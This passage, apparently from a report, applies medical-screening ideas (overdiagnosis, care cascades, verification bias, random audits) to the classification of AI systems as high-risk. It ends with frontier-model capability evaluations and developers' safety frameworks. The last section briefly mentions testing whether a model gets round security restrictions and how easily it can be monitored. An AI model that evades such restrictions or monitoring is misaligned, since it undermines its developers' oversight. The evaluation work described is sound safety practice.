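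Screening can be worthwhile even when it leads to overdiagnosis. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* estimates that mammography leads to 1.25 overdiagnosed cancers for every breast cancer death it prevents, and many women would accept that. The Korean figures, however, show no sign that screening prevented any deaths.

### Looking for the same pattern in AI

Both kinds of overdiagnosis that Ryser and colleagues describe have counterparts in AI. Some use cases meet a legal definition but would never hurt anyone. Others would eventually cause harm if they stayed in use, but the organisation will retire them first, such as a risky tool used only for a six-month pilot.

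To look for overdiagnosis, an organisation or a government could track high-risk labels and serious incidents per 1,000 deployed use cases.

| Labels | Serious incidents | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | Systems have become riskier |
| Rise | Stay flat | Many of the extra labels do no good |
| Rise | Fall | The labels may be working |
| Fall | Stay flat | The dropped labels did little good |

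It could also count the systems that nobody recognised as high-risk until they hurt someone, which resemble cancers found only after they have spread. If the number of high-risk labels doubled and this count didn't fall, the extra labels probably went to the wrong systems.

Nobody seems to have published such figures. The American inventories and the German studies count only labels. The 32 federal use cases that lost their high-impact label in 2025 would be a good group to follow, though agencies may have chosen them for reasons related to their risk.

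Flat incident rates are also weaker evidence in AI than flat death rates are in medicine. AI systems and the controls on them both change quickly, so growing danger and better safeguards could plausibly cancel out for a year or two. People also watch labelled systems more closely and record more of their failures, which could make a label appear to cause incidents.

A record without serious incidents can't show whether high-risk labels helped, because the labels trigger controls and the controls may have prevented incidents. Suppose 100 labelled systems run for a year without a serious incident. By the rule of thumb used earlier for samples with no positives, the yearly incident rate with controls is probably below 3%, but the rate without controls could be 20% or zero.

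Dividing deaths by the number of patients diagnosed can mislead, because the rate rises when diagnoses fall, even if deaths do not change. In Korea, doctors diagnosed far fewer thyroid cancers after 2012. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, found that yearly deaths from the disease rose from 0.76 per 1,000 patients diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 per 1,000 diagnosed in 2018. They ask whether doctors had begun to overlook dangerous cancers.

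Much of that rise occurs because, when doctors stop diagnosing harmless cancers, the same number of deaths is divided among fewer patients. Diagnoses dropped by 45% between 2012 and 2015, which alone would multiply the death rate among patients by about 1.8. The rate actually rose by a factor of about 3.6. Shorter follow-up of recent patients may explain some of the rest, since the most aggressive cancers kill early, but the worry is reasonable. An organisation that narrows its definition of high-risk will also see more incidents per labelled system. It should count incidents per deployed system instead, and check separately for dangerous systems that it no longer labels.

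A randomised trial would be the best way to find out whether labels help. Reviewers would pick borderline use cases, where they were unsure whether a label was worthwhile. Half would get the high-risk controls and half would follow the ordinary rules. Evaluators who didn't know which group each case was in would then count upheld complaints, reversed decisions and serious incidents, along with costs and delays.

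The trial would have to be large. If 4% of systems under ordinary rules caused an incident within a year and the label halved that, researchers would need about 1,140 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The broad screen leads to about 99 confirmed labels a year, so one organisation would need 23 years to fill both groups. Several governments could pool their cases, but withholding controls would be unethical where people might die and illegal where the law requires them.

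The EU has postponed its high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III until December 2027, which allows an easier comparison. Researchers could count incidents in listed uses and in similar unlisted ones, before and after that date. If incidents fell more among the listed uses, the duties would probably be part of the reason. But the counting would have to begin well before the duties start.

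### Cascades in medicine

A flag can also do harm by setting off a *cascade* of further checks, costs and delays. In *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*, Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019) studied the cascades that follow an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, done before cataract surgery. Guidelines advise against routine testing before this low-risk operation because it doesn't improve the results of the surgery.

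The study used insurance claims for 110,183 Americans aged 66 or older with no known heart disease. Of the 12,408 who had the test, 15.9% had at least one event within 90 days that might have been part of a cascade, usually another heart test or a visit to a specialist. Some of them would have had these anyway, but the tested group had 5 to 11 more such events per 100 patients than the untested group. Scaled up to all patients in traditional Medicare, the extra care cost up to $35 million a year, more than ten times the $3.3 million spent on the tests.

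The $35 million estimate may well be too high, because the tested and untested patients probably differed in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. Doctors chose whom to test, and the tested patients' total medical bills were $1,707 higher than the others', but the cascades account for only $565 of that difference. Even a quarter of the estimate would be more than twice the cost of the tests.

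Cascades were more likely in areas with more cardiologists, and the odds were 26% higher when a heart specialist performed the test instead of a primary-care doctor. This may be because sicker patients are more likely to see specialists, but specialists may also find more to follow up. A company with separate committees for privacy, ethics, security and AI might expect a similar pattern.

In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) asked 376 American doctors about incidental findings, meaning results unrelated to the reason for a test. About 94% had seen a cascade of follow-up care that turned up nothing important, and 91% had seen one that did. Doctors saw unproductive cascades more often, with 31% seeing one at least monthly, compared with 15% for productive cascades. Most doctors (87%) said that cascades had harmed their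 patients, usually through worry, inconvenience or cost.

The most useful part of the survey for AI is the doctors' reasons for pursuing their most recent finding. About 59% thought it looked important, but 44% were following local norms and 31% were worried about being sued. More than half knew of no guideline for the situation. The survey relied on memory and had a response rate of 45%, so it is better evidence about motives than about frequency. Lawyers and security officers who review AI systems have similar motives to ask for another assessment.

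### One flagged hiring tool

The hiring tool from earlier could easily set off a cascade. Suppose a flag sends it through five steps, and the team spends the following hypothetical hours on them.

| Step | New questions | Repeated questions | Team hours | Hours spent on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor questions | How was the model trained and tested? | What will the tool do? | 16 | 2 |
| Privacy assessment | Is the use of applicants' data lawful, and how long will the company keep it? | What data does the tool use, and what does the vendor do with it? | 40 | 10 |
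| Rights assessment | Does the tool disadvantage any group? | What data does it use, who checks the ranking, and how can applicants appeal? | 40 | 20 |
| Security review | Who could steal the data or manipulate the ranking? | Where does the data go, and what can the vendor see? | 24 | 8 |
| Legal advice | Which employment and AI laws apply? | What is the tool for, and who makes the final decision? | 20 | 8 |

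The team spends 140 hours in total, including 48 on questions it has already answered. Repeated questions also lead to contradictory answers. If the team tells the privacy office that recruiters read every CV but tells the lawyers that recruiters read only the top fifty, someone has to resolve the discrepancy.

The delay costs more than the repeated work. If each of the five steps takes two weeks and starts when the previous one ends, the project is delayed by ten weeks, which costs $50,000 at the earlier figure of $5,000 a week. The vendor has to answer first, but the privacy, rights and security reviewers could then work at the same time, with legal advice last. That would reduce the delay to six weeks and the cost to $30,000.

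An organisation can save much more by starting the cascade only after second-stage reviewers confirm a flag. The broad screen flags 365 use cases a year, and reviewers confirm about 99. At $50,000 per cascade, running one for every flag would cost $18.25 million a year, compared with about $5 million for the confirmed flags alone.

The order of steps also affects how readily the screen should flag use cases. With the earlier illustrative costs, a review was worthwhile if a use case had at least a 3.8% chance of being risky. If every flag sets off the $50,000 cascade, this threshold rises to 14.6%, and the narrow screen becomes better. If only confirmed flags set it off, the threshold rises to 4.8%, and the broad screen is still better. Some steps can't wait for a flag to be confirmed, because privacy law may require an assessment whether or not anyone flags the AI, but the others usually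 can.

### What a high-risk label costs

Młodawski and Wolniak's *Lightweight AI Governance (LAIG) Framework for SMEs* says that making one AI system comply with the AI Act costs a European company of 50 people €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. It attributes this figure to the European Commission's impact assessment.

The origin of such figures has been disputed since 2021. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Mueller said that a typical small or medium-sized firm deploying a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank whose study provided the numbers, objected. It had estimated that setting up a new quality management system (a company's documented procedures for building and checking its products) would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and that maintaining it would cost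 €71,400 a year. Adding one year's maintenance to the top of the range gives roughly Mueller's figure.

CEPS pointed out that a company pays the full amount only if it has no quality management system, and that the cost falls for later products. Only providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, so a company that just uses a vendor's hiring tool does not. Tech Monitor quotes a response to Mueller that calls the €400,000 a "truly exceptional case", because most of the companies affected already have such systems under product-safety law. Mueller stood by the number.

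According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said their impact assessment leaves out the cost of a quality management system for this reason. The range of €216,000 to €319,000 is so close to CEPS's estimate for building one from scratch that it almost certainly includes that cost. If so, calling it the Commission's estimate for a typical firm is misleading. The range may still be realistic for a startup whose only product ranks CVs, since such a firm has probably never had to follow product-safety law.

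The first high-risk label may therefore cost a firm far more than the second. *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB*, a guide from the software vendor SoftwareSeni, puts the assessment of one hiring tool at €9,500 to €14,500 plus staff time, because the provider can do it without an outside body. The guide lists the cost of the quality management system separately. A German industry study cited in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives an annual cost of €300,000, but more than €200,000 of that is for certification, which a provider may not need if it can assess its own hiring tool. All these figures are forecasts, since the duties have not yet begun.

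How broadly to define high-risk depends partly on what the controls cost. Suppose a correct label prevents a $500,000 loss. If the controls cost $250,000, labelling a group of systems is worthwhile only if more than half of them would otherwise cause that loss. If the controls cost $15,000, it is worthwhile if more than 3% would. The same definition could therefore waste a lot of money at a startup facing the higher cost and very little at a medical-device company facing the lower one.

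There is little evidence on how many projects companies delay or abandon because of a label. Mueller's estimate that the AI Act would cut investment in AI by almost 20% was a forecast, made when the Act was still a proposal. Młodawski and Wolniak interviewed five Polish startups and found that small teams weigh compliance work against tight product schedules and investors' deadlines. This makes delay plausible, but the study didn't measure it. Registers of AI systems don't help much either, because a project dropped at the planning stage may never appear in one.

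An organisation can collect this evidence itself by recording every proposal that a team withdraws after a flag, along with the reason. It should not count every withdrawal as a loss, since a team that abandons a hiring tool because nobody can explain its rankings may have made the right decision.

### Making flags and labels less costly

Teams should answer each factual question once, in a file that all the reviewers use. Młodawski and Wolniak propose keeping the documents that the AI Act requires alongside the software's code. A team can't release the software until it has completed each required item or explained in a sentence why the item doesn't apply. They illustrate the method with an invented credit-scoring company but have not yet measured how much time it saves. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), EU law already allows one outside body to carry out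 both the AI Act assessment and the product-safety assessment for AI in regulated products, if it is qualified for both.

One wrong answer in a shared file can mislead every reviewer. The reviewers should share facts but reach their own conclusions, and at least one should check the most important fact directly, for example by watching recruiters use the tool.

Reviewers also need to know when to stop. In the survey by Ganguli and colleagues, two-thirds of doctors thought it would help if test reports came with recommended next steps. Radiologists have such a rule for thyroid nodules they find by chance. The ASCO Post describes American guidelines that recommend no further evaluation for nodules under 1.5 centimetres, or under 1 centimetre in patients younger than 35. A rule for AI reviews could be equally specific. For instance, the security review could end if the vendor's tool sends no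 data outside the system it runs in, and the security team approved that system within the past year.

Written rules may not be enough to prevent unnecessary assessments. *Variability and Costs of Low-Value Preoperative Testing for Cataract Surgery* examined 69,070 cataract operations at American veterans' hospitals and found that almost half followed at least one unnecessary test, despite guidelines against such tests. *Intervention to reduce low-value preop tests before cataract surgery* (Mathias, 2019) describes a more active programme that cut the share of patients who had a preoperative visit from 93% to 24%, while the share in a comparison group barely changed. The programme saved money for health systems that receive a fixed payment per patient but reduced the income of those that charge for each service. An organisation that pays consultants for each AI assessment likewise gives them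 a financial reason to recommend another one. To counter this, it could require anyone who requests a further assessment to name the decision that the result might change.

It should also be possible to remove a high-risk label. After 2013, Korean surgeons increasingly removed only part of the thyroid, and by 2018 these operations made up 57% of the total. Kim and colleagues found that the death rate among these patients stayed steady. Surgeons presumably chose the less dangerous cancers for the smaller operation, so this doesn't prove that it would suit everyone, but it shows that doctors can reduce treatment selectively.

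Organisations can ease controls on a high-risk system in stages, for example by replacing monthly audits with yearly ones before they remove the label altogether. The evidence should include a number of checked outcomes. If auditors examine 600 randomly chosen decisions by a hiring tool and find none that were unfair, the true rate of unfair decisions is probably below 0.5%. A year without complaints is much weaker evidence, because rejected applicants may not know that a tool ranked them. Someone outside the team should approve the lower tier, and the organisation should restore the old one if the model, the users or the purpose changes. An organisation can remove only its own controls like this. A system that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk needs a legal exception, such as those in Article 6(3).

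If a whole group of systems keeps getting labels that do no good, the definition is probably too wide. Some of the AI Act's definitions are already narrow. For example, the Act lists remote biometric identification as high-risk but excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they say they are, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner is therefore in a different class from a camera that searches a crowd.

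South Korea's experience with thyroid cancer suggests that narrower criteria can work. Its thyroid association restricted needle biopsies in 2010, and *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* shows that diagnoses began to fall in 2012, two years before the public debate about overdiagnosis. Other changes may have contributed. To narrow its own criteria, an organisation could first group its labelled systems by the criterion each one met and look for a large group in which the label changed nothing. If it drops that criterion, it should keep auditing a sample of the group, in case the label was preventing more harm than it seemed to.

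Finally, nobody should call a use case "high-risk" before reviewers have confirmed it. Only 26% of the broad screen's flags are correct, but the label may lead a manager to cancel a project or a customer to refuse to buy it. Labels are also hard to take back, as they are in medicine. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, offered people with small thyroid tumours regular scans instead of surgery, but few accepted. Welch told The ASCO Post that he understood why, since it is always hard once a doctor has said the word "cancer".

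A message can be neutral and still specific, for example "needs review because the tool may reject applicants before a person reads their CVs". The message should also tell the team which work they may continue during the review. When reviewers clear the flag, they should write the reason next to it, so that an auditor who finds the flag two years later doesn't raise the same concern again.

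## Finding the risky systems that the screen cleared

An organisation that reviews only flagged use cases can't know how many risky ones its screen has missed. In the running example, the broad screen flags 365 use cases and clears 635. Suppose for now that reviewers never make a mistake. They find 95 risky use cases among those flagged, and another five risky ones launch without review. The organisation's records then show 95 risky use cases, all flagged, so the screen's sensitivity appears to be 100%. A much worse screen would also appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, because the records never include the risky use cases it missed.

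### Verification bias

Statisticians call this error *verification bias*. It arises when a test's result affects who gets checked against the reference standard. Doctors seldom order a biopsy for someone whose scan looks normal, so the problem is common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals had this bias.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes devised the usual correction, which works only if someone has checked at least some of the cleared cases. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 hypothetical patients.

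| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 50 ÷ 75 × 100 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 5 ÷ 40 × 400 = 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so that figure leaves out most of the missed cancers. The correction assumes that patients without a biopsy have cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result. This gives an estimated 67 detected cancers and 50 missed ones, so sensitivity falls to 67 ÷ (67 + 50), or 57%, while specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

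For an intake screen whose flags all get a review, the formula is short:

Corrected sensitivity = risky flags ÷ (risky flags + *m* × number cleared)

Here *m* is the share of audited clearances that turn out to be risky. The formula works only if the audited cases resemble the unaudited ones. If an organisation audits ten cleared systems because people complained about them and finds that five are risky, the formula would estimate about 318 misses among the 635 cleared systems, which is implausibly high.

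### Auditing a random sample

The simplest way to make the audited cases representative is to choose them at random. Suppose the organisation gives 100 of the 635 cleared use cases a full review, and that five of the 635 are misses. The possible results are as follows.

| Misses found in the audit | Chance of this result | Estimated misses among all 635 | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
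| None | 42% | 0 | 100% |
| One | 40% | 6 | 94% |
| Two | 15% | 13 | 88% |
| Three or more | 3% | 19 or more | 83% or less |

The audit will most likely find nothing, which a manager could easily mistake for proof that the screen is perfect. By the rule of thumb used earlier for samples with no positives, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the screen would have missed 19 risky systems, and its sensitivity would be only 83%.

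Cronin and Vickers show that published medical studies have the same weakness. One study of a cervical cancer test using self-collected swabs had 435 participants and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans with 32 known misses reported a sensitivity of 65%, which would have changed only to 68% with 25 misses or 62% with 40. The precision of the estimate depends mostly on how many misses the checkers find, and they will find few if the screen is good.

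An organisation can partly overcome this by pooling several years of audits. If it audits 100 clearances a year and finds no misses in three years, the miss rate is probably below 1%, or about six systems a year, and sensitivity is probably at least 94%. This only works if the form and the mix of proposals stay much the same.

Reviewers' mistakes are a bigger problem in the audit than in ordinary reviews, because nearly all the audited use cases are harmless. The reviewers in the running example wrongly confirm 5% of harmless use cases, so in an audit of 100 they would report about five false misses and fewer than one real one. The organisation would conclude that its screen's sensitivity is about 73%, when it is actually 95%. It should therefore send every apparent miss to a second panel that doesn't know the first panel's verdict. If the two panels err independently, this removes nearly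 all the false misses.

Auditors should also mix the cleared cases with flagged ones, so that reviewers don't assume the cases are safe. The audit needs its own staff time, since the team in the earlier queueing example could complete 400 reviews a year and already had 365 to do. But an organisation that reviews a random sample of 200 proposals to measure its base rate, as suggested earlier, will already have examined about 127 cleared cases.

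An audit like this is worth doing because the organisation may learn that its screen is much worse than it thought. A screen that misses 19 risky systems a year instead of five lets through an extra $6.3 million of harm that reviewers could have prevented. The risky systems caught during the audit won't usually cover its cost. At $5,000 each, 100 reviews cost $500,000 and will catch an average of 0.7 risky systems, which avoids about $350,000 in losses.

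### Looking where misses are more likely

Auditors can find more misses by concentrating on doubtful cases. Suppose 135 of the 635 cleared use cases scored just below the threshold, and these include four of the five misses. If auditors review 100 of the 635 at random, the chance that they find no misses is 42%. If they instead review 70 of the 135 and 30 of the other 500, the chance falls to 5%.

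The results then need weighting, because the auditors examined about half of the doubtful group and only 6% of the rest. For each group, the organisation divides the number of misses found by the number of cases sampled and multiplies by the size of the group, then adds the two results. Suppose the auditors find two misses among the 70 cases sampled from the doubtful group and none among the 30 from the rest. The weighted estimate is 2 ÷ 70 × 135, or about four misses, which gives a sensitivity of 96%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 2% of 635, or about 13 misses, and the sensitivity would be 88%.

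The drawback of this design is that thirty clean reviews can't rule out a miss rate of 10% among the other 500 systems, which would be 50 systems. Targeted sampling catches risky systems near the threshold better, but random sampling is better for discovering that the form misses a whole kind of danger. With only 100 reviews, choosing at least half at random seems sensible.

Auditors can also search by topic. In 2022, as in the previous year, the NeurIPS ethics chairs searched for keywords such as surveillance, facial recognition and biometric data generation in papers that technical reviewers had not flagged. Luccioni and colleagues say that some of the papers had clear ethical problems but don't report how many. Because the keywords came from topics that had needed extra scrutiny before, the method takes little effort and catches familiar problems, but both the reviewers and the search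 would miss a new kind of problem.

Results from a targeted sample are also weak evidence about the systems outside it. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports a failure rate of two-thirds. The auditors used a risk analysis to choose the nine, so we can't infer that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

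### What outside auditors have found

The clearest re-examination of earlier clearances comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. The city's consumer and worker protection department checked 32 of these audits and found one problem, which would suggest that almost every employer was complying. When the state comptroller's office checked the same 32, it found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department was checking compliance, not screening for risk, and some of the 17 may not be violations.

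Those 32 audits also leave out employers that published nothing. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a check of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports. Some of the other 253 may not use a tool that the law covers, so the count doesn't show how many broke the law. But the researchers suspected that employers were posting favourable audits and withholding bad ones. If so, even a perfect check of the published audits would make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

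American inspectors have also disputed individual classifications. Managers at the Small Business Administration said that a model the agency was piloting to detect fraud in pandemic loans was not a high-impact use. The agency's inspector general concluded that it was, because the model could flag loans as fraudulent (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The pilot was also missing from the agency's inventory. GAO found that the inventory at the IRS, the tax agency, left out several AI tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that some of the IRS's hundreds of AI uses have not yet had a risk assessment.

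Unlisted systems, which never went through intake, can matter as much as wrongly cleared ones. Suppose the broad screen flags 95 of the 100 risky systems it sees, and another ten are unlisted. The screen's sensitivity is still 95%, but the programme as a whole flags only 95 of 110 risky systems, or 86%. An organisation can look for unlisted systems in purchase records, expense claims and network logs.

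In the Netherlands, 70 government bodies reported 433 AI systems to auditors, having classed most of them as minimal risk. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that the bodies had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. The classifications were not based on a formal risk assessment, according to the auditors' slides, *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024). One body said it had put simple AI in the lowest class and expected to reclassify some systems once it did the exercise properly. The auditors thought that organisations might have an incentive to understate risk. However, they relied on what the organisations reported and did not reclassify the systems themselves, so the number of wrong labels is unknown.

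Canada's system has a similar gap. Departments score their own projects and don't have to involve the central team, whose director told Kaye that the assessments vary in quality. Internal reviewers also warned that the rules cover too little of the government's AI, according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*. No Canadian body seems to have published a re-scoring of systems in the lowest tier.

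Regulators in the European Union can correct misses. Under Article 80 of the EU AI Act, national authorities must evaluate a system if they have "sufficient reason" to think its provider wrongly used an exception to avoid the high-risk class. If they find the system is high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance. Evaluations that start from suspicion will find some misses, but they can't show how common misses are, for the same reason that complaints can't. The European Commission's *Article 80* summary says that authorities can also perform checks. They could draw a random sample of exempted systems from the registrations that providers must file, though providers who decide that their system isn't on the list of high-risk uses at all don't have to register.

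*AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), from Dutch regulators, calls random sampling a valuable tool for reducing the risks of using algorithms to choose which people to investigate. A benefits office that investigates only the people its algorithm selects will not find the cases the algorithm missed, just as an AI office that reviews only flagged systems will not find the risky ones its screen cleared.

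### Incidents in cleared systems

Cancer-screening programmes can also estimate what they missed without doing biopsies on people whose screening result was clear. They count *interval cancers*, the cancers that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. In the Swedish mammography trial described earlier, the AI-supported group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists had found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening, so sensitivity was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%.

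The AI counterpart of an interval cancer is a serious incident in a system that the screen cleared. Some interval cancers were already visible on the last mammogram, while others grew afterwards. Similarly, a cleared system may have been risky from the start or may have changed since. To tell these apart and calculate a rate, an incident log has to record:

- an identifier that links the incident to the system's intake form, including the answers and the version of the form;
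- the dates of the clearance and the incident;
- the model, data, users and permissions on both dates;
- what happened, how serious it was on a fixed scale, and whether it is the kind of harm the screen is meant to find;
- who noticed it and how.

To interpret the number of incidents, the organisation also needs to know how many cleared systems are running and how heavily people use them. For example, three incidents among 50 systems is a much higher rate than three among 600.

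Someone should then compare each incident with the original form. If the team gave a wrong answer, the organisation needs better checks on answers. If every answer was right and still is, a question is missing or the threshold is too high. If the answers were right at the time but no longer are, the organisation should have screened the system again.

Incident counts are usually too low. Suppose each of the five missed systems has a 40% chance of causing a serious incident within a year, and half of all incidents reach the log. The log would then contain an average of one such incident a year, and none in about a third of years. If only one incident in ten reached the log, the average would be one every five years.

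Even when people try to report a problem, the report can get lost. New York's auditors made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department that enforces the law, according to DLA Piper. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still has no formal process for public concerns about the AI its own agencies use. Many people harmed by an AI system, such as rejected job applicants, don't know that one was used.

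An organisation can estimate how many incidents are missing from its log by comparing it with a separate source. Say the log has 20 incidents, a user survey finds 15, and five appear in both. The log has a third of the incidents in the survey. If it also has a third of all incidents, there were about 60 in total. The true number is probably higher, because serious incidents tend to appear in both sources and minor ones in neither. Test calls like the New York auditors' are another cheap check.

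Incident rates for cleared and reviewed systems are hard to compare, because people usually watch reviewed systems more closely.

### When to screen again

A correct clearance can go out of date. If 2% of the 630 harmless systems that the broad screen cleared become risky within a year, that adds about 13 risky systems, more than twice as many as the screen originally missed.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functionality or scope changes. A team may not know whether a particular update counts, so the rule should list the changes that do.

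| What changes | Reopen the case if | Usually leave it closed if |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor replaces it, or a new version can use tools or take new kinds of input | The vendor fixes a fault and the team's tests give the same results |
| Data | The system starts using a new source or a new kind of personal data | The same source supplies more records |
| Users | The public gets access, or the system affects a new group of people | More staff in the same role start using it |
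| Autonomy | Someone removes a human check, or the system can now send, buy or delete things by itself | The team adds a check |
| Purpose | The output starts to influence a different decision | The output looks different but serves the same decision |

Vendors can replace a model without telling customers, so the purchase contract should require notice. A system can also become riskier without any change to its software. For example, an organisation might clear the hiring tool because recruiters read every CV. If applications double and recruiters start to read only the top fifty, the tool becomes much riskier. Scheduled rescreening can catch this if the form asks what recruiters did last month rather than what the procedure says.

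A team that fills in the same form again for an unchanged system will mostly repeat its original mistake. A yearly rescreen should therefore concentrate on what has changed, and the random audit should be used to find risky systems that earlier screens missed.

The form also goes out of date. Suppose 10% of proposals are risky, and the form asks whether a system uses a general-purpose language model. At first, the answer is "yes" for 60% of risky proposals and 15% of harmless ones. The question flags about 20% of all proposals, and a "yes" raises the chance that a proposal is risky from 10% to 31%. A few years later, when nearly every product contains such a model, the answer is "yes" for 90% of risky proposals and 80% of harmless ones. The question now flags 81% of all proposals, and a "yes" raises the chance that a proposal is risky only to 11%.

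A rising flag rate is a reason to investigate before deleting the question, since proposals may really be getting riskier. If the share of flags that reviewers confirm holds steady as flags increase, proposals probably are getting riskier. If that share falls towards the base rate, the question has probably stopped working. The organisation needs the random audit here too, because a question is useful only if "yes" cases are risky more often than "no" cases, and reviewers rarely see the "no" cases.

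### What to publish

An organisation could publish six measures each year without revealing anything about individual projects.

| Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Use cases screened, and the share flagged by each question | Whether the screen is becoming stricter, or a question has stopped discriminating |
| Share of flags that reviewers confirmed | How much of the reviewers' work goes on false alarms |
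| Cleared cases audited, how auditors chose them, and misses found | The likely range of the screen's sensitivity |
| Serious incidents per 100 running systems, separately for cleared and reviewed ones | Whether cleared systems do harm that the audit did not predict |
| AI systems found running without an intake form | How much AI avoids the screen altogether |
| Systems rescreened after a change, and how many moved to a higher tier | Whether clearances are going out of date |

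The audit result should always include its uncertainty. "No misses in 100 audited cases, so there could be up to about 19 among the 635 cleared" is much more informative than "no misses found". Someone outside the AI office should choose the sample, because an office that wants to report no misses could audit only low-risk systems, such as the meeting-notes tools.

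## Screening frontier models for dangerous capabilities

Developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, can't audit a random sample of clearances because each develops only a few major models a year. They also screen whole models instead of use cases, so their target condition is a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers. Most of the developers describe capability levels that would call for stronger safeguards and use test results to judge whether a model has reached one.

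Testing usually has two stages. Automated tests, such as virology questions or simulated hacking tasks, are cheap enough to run on many versions of a model. Developers can set the threshold for further testing low, so that a model reaches it before becoming dangerous. Experts then examine the models that reach it. They may spend weeks trying to get dangerous help out of a model, which is one form of *red-teaming*, or run a trial to measure how much it helps novices.

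In a novice trial, some volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help, and others attempt it with only the internet. If 10% succeed with the internet alone, researchers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the model doubles this rate. If the task involves laboratory work, the trial could take months, and the developer may have a better model before it ends.

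### Three developers' thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows this two-stage pattern closely. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. For each level, the company sets an "alert threshold" that a model should reach first. The gap between the two is a safety buffer, because a model could otherwise reach the critical level between assessments. The higher haemoglobin cut-off described earlier left a similar margin.

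When a model reaches an alert threshold, DeepMind's experts, with outside help if needed, assess how close it is to the critical level. Updated versions of a model may first get a quicker check to decide whether they need a full assessment. In this check, the company looks at features such as size and general benchmark scores, and may run a lighter set of automated tests.

Under the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025, OpenAI first runs automated tests, called "scalable evaluations", and then checks the results with "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. A model at the "High" capability level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation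 of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels. Its original policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards for models with particular capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still lists capability thresholds. But it recommends that a developer whose model crosses one make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet that standard if its competitors don't. It plans to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

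The three companies define the danger from biological and chemical weapons in similar terms.

| Developer | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI ("High") | The model can meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats |
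| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

None of these definitions sets a numerical threshold for how much help is too much. Two reviewers could read the same trial and classify the model differently because one considers doubling a novice's chance of success significant and the other requires a tenfold increase.

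### From research to staff use to release

A developer's employees use a model before the public does, so a check just before public release comes too late to protect the developer. OpenAI set out its reviews for the earlier stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It divides a model's life into research, staff use and release, and a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the checks in detail.

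| Move | Main checks beforehand |
|---|---|
| Research to staff use | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended and how easily others can monitor it, including whether it gets round security restrictions and how it acts in replays of past coding work |
| Staff use to release | Further safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards, a review of alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, outside testing |

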